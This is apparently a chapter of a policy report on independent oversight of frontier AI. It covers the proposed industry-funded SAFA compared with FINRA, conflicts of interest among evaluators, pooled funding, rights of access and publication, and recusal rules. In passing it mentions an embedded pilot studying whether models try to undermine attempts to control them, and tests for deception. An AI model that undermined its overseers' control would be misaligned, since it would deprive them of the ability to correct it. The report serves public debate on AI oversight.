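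The main difference between evaluation and standard-setting is that a test judges one company's model. A committee member who wants to hurt a competitor through a general rule has to find wording that harms only that competitor. If OpenAI's staff had a say in how testers judged an Anthropic model, they could harm Anthropic with a single decision about whether a particular safeguard counts. They could also be too lenient, because Anthropic's staff might judge OpenAI's next model. Hydrolevel was not protected by this kind of reciprocity, because it was a small newcomer with no seat on the subcommittee and nothing to offer in return.

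The speed of AI development makes this problem worse. Internet standards took more than two years on average, while a frontier developer may release two models within a month. No committee can hold a full round of drafts and votes every time testers ask how a rule applies to a new kind of model or safeguard. Someone will have to answer quickly, probably a few experts who know the technology well, and many of them will work for developers or have done so recently. Hardin was in much the same position when he answered the letter about time delays.

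## The plan for an industry-funded AI standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and runs on their fees. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to make and enforce rules for its own members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates the stock market, supervises it. The first proposals for an AI equivalent included government supervision, but the plan that the three companies were pursuing in September 2026 left it out.

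### Two proposals in July

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would decide which models counted as "Frontier-class" by their scores on a set of benchmarks. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

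The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. It would write the first tests in consultation with developers and later build secret ones, so developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Industry would provide most of the authority's funding. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award in computing. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

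Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported unusually warm praise for the proposal from Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Even David Sacks, who had generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. But the heads of the leading developers disagreed about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block releases from the day it opened. Altman wanted an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

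On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Claims Journal, which carried the report, noted that President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan and that its funding and the SEC's exact role were unclear. The SEC already supervises FINRA, but its powers cover the securities industry, so Congress would probably have had to extend them before the SEC could require AI developers to join the new regulator.

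### From a stalled order to SAFA

In early August, the leading developers agreed at the White House to the voluntary review framework, which the administration has not published. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive at around the same time, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

The White House drafted the separate executive order that the standards body needed, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before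 it got more involved.

The three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

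According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

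The group was also discussing who might lead SAFA. The names included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

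### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models during training and use, and a separate internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

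The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and mentioned no penalty for breaking it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord did create work for a body like SAFA. Developers have promised to use outside auditors, but the accord doesn't settle what an auditor must check or who is qualified. It also committed Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed new rules, to regular talks about standards.

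In October the White House launched its Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows FINRA well. His permission would again give the government some part in the project, though a much smaller one than the SEC has in FINRA's work. As far as is publicly known, SAFA had not launched by early December 2026, and Clayton had not said whether it was the organisation he would approve.

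### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by fees from its more than 3,000 member firms (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to give up that business.

FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA's disciplinary panels can fine, suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

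FINRA writes its own rules but must file changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, which is stricter than the balance rules of many standards committees.

The government's part in this matters legally. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to use so much power without government review.

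### FINRA's record

Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. According to Kahn, FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises law firms in securities disputes, but it worked from public records. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

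The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a history of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Of those who lost their jobs over misconduct, 44 per cent found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA left many repeat offenders in business, but the economists could find this only because it makes brokers' records public. CAISI does not publish its tests of American models.

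FINRA also missed much larger frauds. In 2009 its own review committee found that it had failed to follow up on warnings about Allen Stanford, who had stolen billions of dollars from investors. The SEC, a government agency, made the same mistakes. Its staff had suspected Stanford since 1997, and it also failed to act on detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud. Industry funding therefore can't be the whole explanation for FINRA's failures.

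No government agency has policed the same brokers under the same conditions, so it is hard to say whether one would do better or worse than FINRA. But FINRA's record suggests that a self-regulatory organisation can be lenient even with strong legal powers, a supervisor and a public majority.

### What SAFA would share with FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
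| Writes rules for its industry | Yes | Yes, on testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Industry pays | Yes, through compulsory fees | Expected, but the amounts and shares are unknown |
| Membership by law | Yes | No |
| Government approval of rules | Yes, by the SEC | No |
| Public majority on the board | Yes | Unknown, though Hassabis wanted an independent majority |
| Examines members itself | Yes | Undecided |
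| Can fine or expel members | Yes | Unknown |
| Appeal to a government agency | Yes | No |
| Public records of misconduct | Yes | Unknown |

Like FINRA, SAFA would have industry funding and write rules, which are the parts of FINRA that companies can most easily set up themselves. It would lack the parts that need a government. The three founding companies still have to decide most of the open questions, including the board and the penalties.

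Contracts could fill some of the gaps. Members could agree in advance to give testers access, pay fines and accept an arbitrator's decision, and a court could enforce the agreement. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company that disliked its treatment could decline to renew.

SAFA would also depend much more on each member than FINRA does. If three companies paid equal shares and one left, the budget would fall by a third. The other two would each have to pay 50% more to make up the difference, or SAFA would have to cut its staff. FINRA's managers have much less to fear from an angry member, because the member can't leave without closing its brokerage business.

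### The case for industry money

Supporters point first to government evaluators' shortage of staff and computing power. Hassabis argues that the authority needs "substantial" funding to hire world-class experts and run large-scale tests, and that industry is the most likely source. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million supports his argument. Developers could easily pay ten times as much, and a body outside the civil service could offer salaries closer to those the developers pay.

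A private body could also move faster. It could hire without waiting for Congress to pass a budget, and it could replace a test as soon as models began to score close to full marks, which most standards committees would be too slow to do.

Developers also want consistent rules. After the export controls in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its models with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". With a published standard, a company could find out the requirements in advance, and its rivals would have to meet the same ones.

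The plan also has a political argument in its favor. The administration doesn't want a licensing agency, so the realistic alternative to an industry-funded body may be to have none. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but concedes that it may be the closest thing to regulation available under the current government.

The arguments about pay and computing are strong, but they support industry funding more than industry control. A government could charge developers a compulsory fee and spend it on testers whom the developers did not choose. The argument about speed assumes that the three companies would agree quickly, but rivals can take as long to agree as any committee.

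### Paying one's own examiner

A company that pays for its own examination can pressure the examiner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding with the way credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis.

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a bond is to be repaid. Banks that sold bonds backed by home loans paid rating agencies to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the one that promised the highest, so a strict agency lost business. Banks also knew the agencies' methods and could design a bond that barely qualified for the top rating. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

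Supporters of the FINRA model can reply that the comparison is unfair. The rating agencies competed for customers, while FINRA has no competitors. Brokers also pay it general fees that don't depend on the results of their examinations. If every frontier developer had to use SAFA and pay a fixed share, none could switch to a more lenient evaluator.

The reply works for a compulsory body, but SAFA would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad result could leave, which would have much the same effect as hiring another agency. The plan to certify auditors raises the same problem. If SAFA certifies ten auditors and each developer chooses and pays its own, the auditors will compete for developers' business, just as the rating agencies competed for the banks' business. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further than FINRA and keep all industry money out of writing the standards.

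### Cohere's charge of a "cartel"

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his blog post, in which he accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was about who writes the rules, who can take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

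Cohere has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it was criticising, but others share its worry. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier, so most small developers would pay nothing, and by reserving board seats for open-source representatives. SAFA's planners don't expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers at first. This would spare those companies the cost of the early tests, but it may also exclude them from writing the rules. A start-up whose model crossed the threshold in 2028 would have to pass tests that its largest competitors had designed two years earlier.

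SAFA could also be challenged in court as a cartel. Brokers who agree on rules through FINRA have some protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises those rules. SAFA's members would probably not have that protection, and the rulings on Allied Tube and the boiler code show that a private standards body can be liable when a member uses it against a competitor. A coordinated slowdown would be riskier still, because rivals that agree to hold back products are restricting supply. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

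Supporters might welcome this legal risk, because it would discourage the founding companies from using SAFA against a newcomer. But it could also discourage them from agreeing to anything strict. Government supervision would reduce the risk, which gives the companies themselves one reason to want that supervision back.

### Who counts as a member of the public

A public majority protects the public only if the public members are independent. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually turns away from the public's priorities. This could happen under FINRA's by-laws, which class someone as an industry governor if they have worked for a broker within the past year. An executive who retired 13 months ago may therefore be able to sit as a public member.

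The problem would be worse in AI, because so few people who understand frontier models have never worked for a developer. Even the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have industry ties, since Hinton spent about ten years at Google and LeCun led AI research at Meta. 李 describes Christiano, one of SAFA's possible advisers, as both a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI. If he joined SAFA and kept both posts, he would have ties to a company being tested, the government's testers and the body that wrote the standards.

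Banning everyone with such ties would leave SAFA short of expertise and exclude people like Barnes and Christiano, who have spent years arguing for tougher tests. A longer gap than FINRA's one year would help, as would a rule against holding developers' shares, because shares can give a former employee a much larger financial stake in a company than most current employees have.

### Acceptance outside the United States

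The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. It also expects the public to distrust a body that measures what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. Two days before the SAFA report, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

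Hassabis sees the American body as a starting point for shared international standards. Kahn suggests this could happen without a treaty. Many countries rely in practice on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge whether a medicine is safe, and they might come to rely on a strict American test of AI models too. But the FDA is a government agency that can keep a drug off the market. Other countries would have less reason to trust a test that AI companies paid for and could refuse to take.

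Kahn points out that even a test that every commercial developer had to pass would leave a gap. A government that built a dangerous model for its own military would not have to submit it for testing, because it would not need to sell the model in America.

### No power to compel

SAFA would have no legal means of making a developer submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

 

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent audits to check that companies had met the standards. Hassabis proposed making the tests compulsory once they had been shown to work, but only a government can require them, and SAFA's founders have gone ahead without one.

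The Council on Foreign Relations argues that an oversight body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies choose to show it, no matter how independent its board is.

Supporters can answer that pressure without legal force often works. Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab", and a developer that walked out of SAFA would have to explain itself to customers and the press. Six companies signed the September accord although nothing obliged them to. Such pressure probably works best for promises that are easy to keep. A developer that stood to lose a month of sales might decide to accept the criticism.

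Two former officials argue that self-regulation is not enough on its own. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026), Graham Steele draws on the history of financial regulation and allows self-regulatory organisations a narrow role under public oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings), Tom Wheeler stresses the need to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. Neither rules out SAFA, but both would make it one part of a larger system that does not yet exist.

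A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in 2023, was more cynical. According to 李, this person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to respond to public worry about a risk.

### Gadinis's alternative

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opposes a regulator under White House control but also wants the standard-setters to be independent of industry. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he discusses *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026 that he reads as putting every federal agency except the Federal Reserve under the president's control. On that reading, the president could dismiss any official in charge of an AI regulator at will. Gadinis applies this to the Treasury's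 plan too. By his account, the new body would report to a Treasury official, not to the SEC as Bloomberg had said. On his reading of the ruling, the difference matters little because the president could also dismiss the SEC's commissioners.

Gadinis argues that developers already have much of what they need, such as safety frameworks, internal reviews and reports on each model, but lack a written standard and independent auditors to check whether a company has met it. He bases his model on accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it operated like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board independent of the firms that funded it. Members had to leave those firms and work for the board full-time, and a foundation outside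 the firms' control paid their salaries. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto, but only over appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

The accounting model is a good answer to the fear of political control, and CAISI's record in 2026 gives some grounds for that fear. It also offers a way to win acceptance abroad, since governments adopted accounting standards that no single country had written. But SAFA, as planned in September, looks more like the accounting profession's own standards committee of 1973 than the independent board that replaced it in 2001.

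The accounting precedent is weaker on audits. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before its collapse in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board under the SEC to inspect auditors. It also required companies to pay a fee to fund both that board and the American accounting standard-setter. Accountants therefore got independent standards and better audits with substantial help from the state.

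The SEC could demand changes from the London committee because companies wanted to sell shares in the United States. The White House has comparable power over AI developers, as it showed with the export controls in June. It could refuse to recognise SAFA until its founders gave up control of the standards, but in September it asked them to police themselves.

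## Rules that limit the influence of industry seats

Limits on votes, such as ANSI's one-third balance rule, Regulation 2022/2480 and FINRA's public majority, would change little at CAISI or the UK AISI, where developers have no votes. Developers influence these bodies mainly through access, money, staff and comments on drafts, and each of these needs its own rule.

### Separating standards, tools and tests

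In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose dividing the work among three separately funded groups. The first would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The second would build shared tools, such as practice networks and the software that runs a test. The third, testers from public-interest institutions, would then evaluate the models. AI companies could pay for the tools and lend engineers to build them, but they could not fund the specifications.

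The split would remove a developer's financial influence over the threshold for concern. For example, if a specification required stronger safeguards for any model that completed a network attack in a fifth of its attempts, Google could pay for the simulated network but not the salaries of the people who set the threshold at a fifth.

Nobody has tried this for frontier models. In accounting, a similar division has protected the rules better than it has protected the audits, because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

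Testing tools can also influence results. If the shared software stopped every model after 10 million tokens, a model that needed 100 million to finish an attack would score lower and appear to be below the threshold. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest that MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, could handle the industry's money, but its members include Google and Nvidia. Testers would therefore need the right to inspect the tools and change their settings.

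Writing specifications is cheap compared with running tests, but funding with no link to the industry is hard to find. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that many evaluators are tied to AI companies through billionaires and their charitable foundations. Public funding avoids that problem but gives politicians more control.

### Levies paid into a common pool

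A developer that pays its tester directly can hire a more lenient one next time. Under a compulsory levy, all developers would pay into a pool, and its managers would choose and pay the testers.

The best evidence on such rules comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran there with 473 plants. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

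Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the pool would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Measuring a chimney's emissions a second time is also easier than checking whether a tester tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities.

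*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose models, an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company. Five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. By comparison, Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to rotate between companies.

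The proposed fund would be voluntary, so a company could still punish it by ceasing to contribute. A law could prevent that, as American law does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. The board's inspectors are willing to embarrass the profession. In 2023 they reported that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46 per cent of the audits inspected, though the inspectors deliberately choose risky ones.

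Even compulsory fees can come with conditions. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. The agency's staff disputed the data. A levy on AI developers would be safer if they had no say in the testers' timetable.

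### A legal right of access

Pooled funding doesn't help testers who can't get access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' own safety body, says its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". Evaluators without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

The European Commission already has a legal right of access, and the EU's voluntary code of practice calls on developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). For countries without such a law, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a single contract covering both multiyear funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly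 withdraw either.

A right of access does little if the office that holds it lacks the resources to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could satisfy the law by waiting for CAISI to miss its deadline and then releasing the model. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six models a year, CAISI would have 30 to test, and its whole budget would come to about $330,000 per model.

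Companies sometimes offer deeper access than any law has yet obtained. In September 2026 the heads of several developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, responded with an open letter signed by more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum asks for the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors have, and for protection from lawsuits and lost funding after an unflattering report.

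OpenAI announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, studying whether its models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The pilot may still produce better evidence than a month of outside queries. But OpenAI decides whether to run a second one, and a legal right to access would matter most after a harsh first report.

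### The right to publish

A company can have good reasons to review an evaluator's draft, but if the evaluator has a right to publish, the company cannot use that review to suppress a bad result.

An evaluator's right to disclose redactions may still leave readers without important evidence. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that it had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

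The agreement still let METR publish its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The agreement did much less to protect readers' ability to check these conclusions.

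The length of the review also matters. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That is sensible for a flaw an attacker could exploit right away, but without a deadline, a company could delay a report indefinitely by fixing problems slowly.

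Software security offers a precedent for publication deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. By Google's figures, companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Ninety days would be too long for most AI findings, because a developer may have replaced the model by then. An evaluator could publish its conclusion after two weeks and hold back the details of an unfixed flaw for longer.

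Some details should probably stay secret permanently, because a full report on a biological test could serve as instructions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default. It makes an exception, which the UK AISI's summary calls "selective disclosure", for weapons data and methods of getting round safeguards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would set up three tiers from the start: public ratings, findings for the developer alone, and classified details of dangerous abilities.

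SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, already works in roughly this way. It lets developers mark confidential business information in a draft but does not let them hide poor results, and it reports whether redactions affected its conclusions. SecureBio itself decides what hazardous material to withhold, after consulting outside experts or checking an established list. Even a rating published without details can carry some risk, because criminals could use it to choose a model.

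A time limit on company review would not have prevented CAISI's publication pause in June 2026, because the government ordered the pause. A public body would need a legal right to publish, and the law would have to bind ministers and White House officials as well as companies.

### Recusal and waiting periods

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Its members can help develop methods for testing general-purpose models and can formally alert the office to a model they think poses a serious risk across the EU. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) suggested that the panel could also house a group of vetted researchers who would keep testing standards up to date.

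Article 68 of the Act requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, which is much stricter than requiring them to recuse themselves from cases involving one company. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each must file a public declaration of interests. The AI Office must manage any remaining conflicts. But the article sets no waiting period for someone who has just left a developer. The 12-month check on past contracts applies only to the outside experts the Commission hires to evaluate models.

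The panel is too new to have much of a record, so the better evidence comes from medicine. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied votes on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug had about 50 per cent higher odds of voting for it than members with no ties. Those who sat on that company's advisory board were even more likely to vote for it. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

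The last finding suggests that a consultant who works for several AI developers might be less biased towards any one client than a consultant who works only for OpenAI. The finding would be less reassuring when a body is deciding how strict to be with all developers, because the consultant's clients may then want the same decision.

Bak-Coleman reports that the two main American cardiology associations use a milder rule. A panel member with a relevant tie, including one to the maker of a competing product, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

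The breadth of the rule matters a great deal to a small office. Suppose a team has 12 testers, and eight of them used to work for developers, two at each of four companies. If testers have to avoid only their former employer's models, ten can still test any one of those companies' models. If they also have to avoid competitors' models, only four can, and none of those four has ever trained a frontier model. A strict rule can therefore leave the team relying on the developer's own engineers for knowledge of how frontier models are trained.

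A better-paid career in public testing would reduce the drawbacks of these rules, because fewer people would need to come from developers or go back to them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest scholarships in return for government service, like those American intelligence agencies offer. Such scholarships would take years to produce experienced testers.

### Paying for consumer, union and academic experts

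Recusal keeps some people out of a decision but doesn't bring anyone else in. The EU funds consumer, environmental and union groups to take part, but the roughly €2.6 million a year they share would pay for only about 25 experts across all industries. The EU also pays individual specialists, including academics, through its StandICT.eu programme.

The funding has supported some useful work. The consumer group ANEC developed a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights, and presented it in October 2025 with help from a philanthropic fund.

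ETUC's newsletter also shows how limited the coverage is. None of the newsletter's contributors could attend the international AI committee's plenary in Sydney that October, so they had to work out what had happened from the documents.

Changes in procedure can undo some of the benefit. In the same month, the board that oversees JTC 21 asked it to form small groups of experts who were "already active" to finish six of its most delayed drafts. The board also allowed a draft to skip the final formal vote if it did well in the public consultation. Both measures made sense for a committee running years late, but a union expert who can spare one day a week is less likely to get a place in a small group than a company employee who works on standards full-time. Some members objected, and the chair wrote a plan to address their concerns.

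In the United States, NIST would have to use a separate grant to pay a consumer group for its time, because the contract for its consortium doesn't allow members to receive government money.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll which found that 86 per cent of Americans would back independent safety standards even if those standards slowed AI development. These supporters may still want very different standards, which is a reason to pay for several kinds of expert.

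### Assessors who take no developer money

The Federation of American Scientists has made two proposals for assessors that are more independent of developers. Under the first, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres to assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff with clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

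Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the American scheme for approving cloud services, in which officials decide after outside assessors report. Cloud companies hire those assessors, a weakness the federation's plan would avoid.

The centres have long done secret technical work for the government but have little public record of testing frontier models for release. The arrangement removes the developer's money but keeps the government's, and the centres would depend on the Defense Department, which buys AI and spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic. A laboratory that found Anthropic's safeguards excellent might have to report a finding its sponsor did not want. The arrangement also adds another step to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

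The other proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), relies on private auditors under federal oversight. A clearinghouse would accredit them, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. Unlike the research centres, these auditors would ultimately be paid by the industry, but a developer could not choose its auditor or threaten to replace it. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging evidence for this part of the plan.

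Participation would be optional, which is a serious weakness because the companies most likely to fail an audit would have the strongest reason to stay out. The clearinghouse would also need enough auditors to choose from. If it accredited three and two had conflicts of interest, the developer would know in advance which auditor it would get.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Independent evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, and Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early users. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it.

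AEF-1 says that the company being tested must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest. One evaluator, SecureBio, says it asks for versions of a model without safeguards, chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. It also says it sometimes asks companies to cover its costs but never accepts payment that depends on the result.

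The rules on jobs are weaker. The standard's checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left such a job last month or expects an offer next month. Scientific journals usually cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found that a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess the company, and that METR had correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The evidence came from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. Disclosure let readers discount the result but did not remove the evaluator from the project.

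The standard also requires an evaluator to disclose any stake held in it by a competitor of the developer it evaluates, but doesn't expressly ban control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. A small investment may not matter, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a stricter rule would require someone to check.

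AEF-1 can do little about an evaluator's hope of being invited back, because only the developer or a government can guarantee future access. It is also self-regulation, since evaluators wrote it. It covers payment and control reasonably well, and a government could adopt it as a minimum and add a waiting period and a ban on discussing jobs during an assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for its pilot.

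### A dispute a week before release

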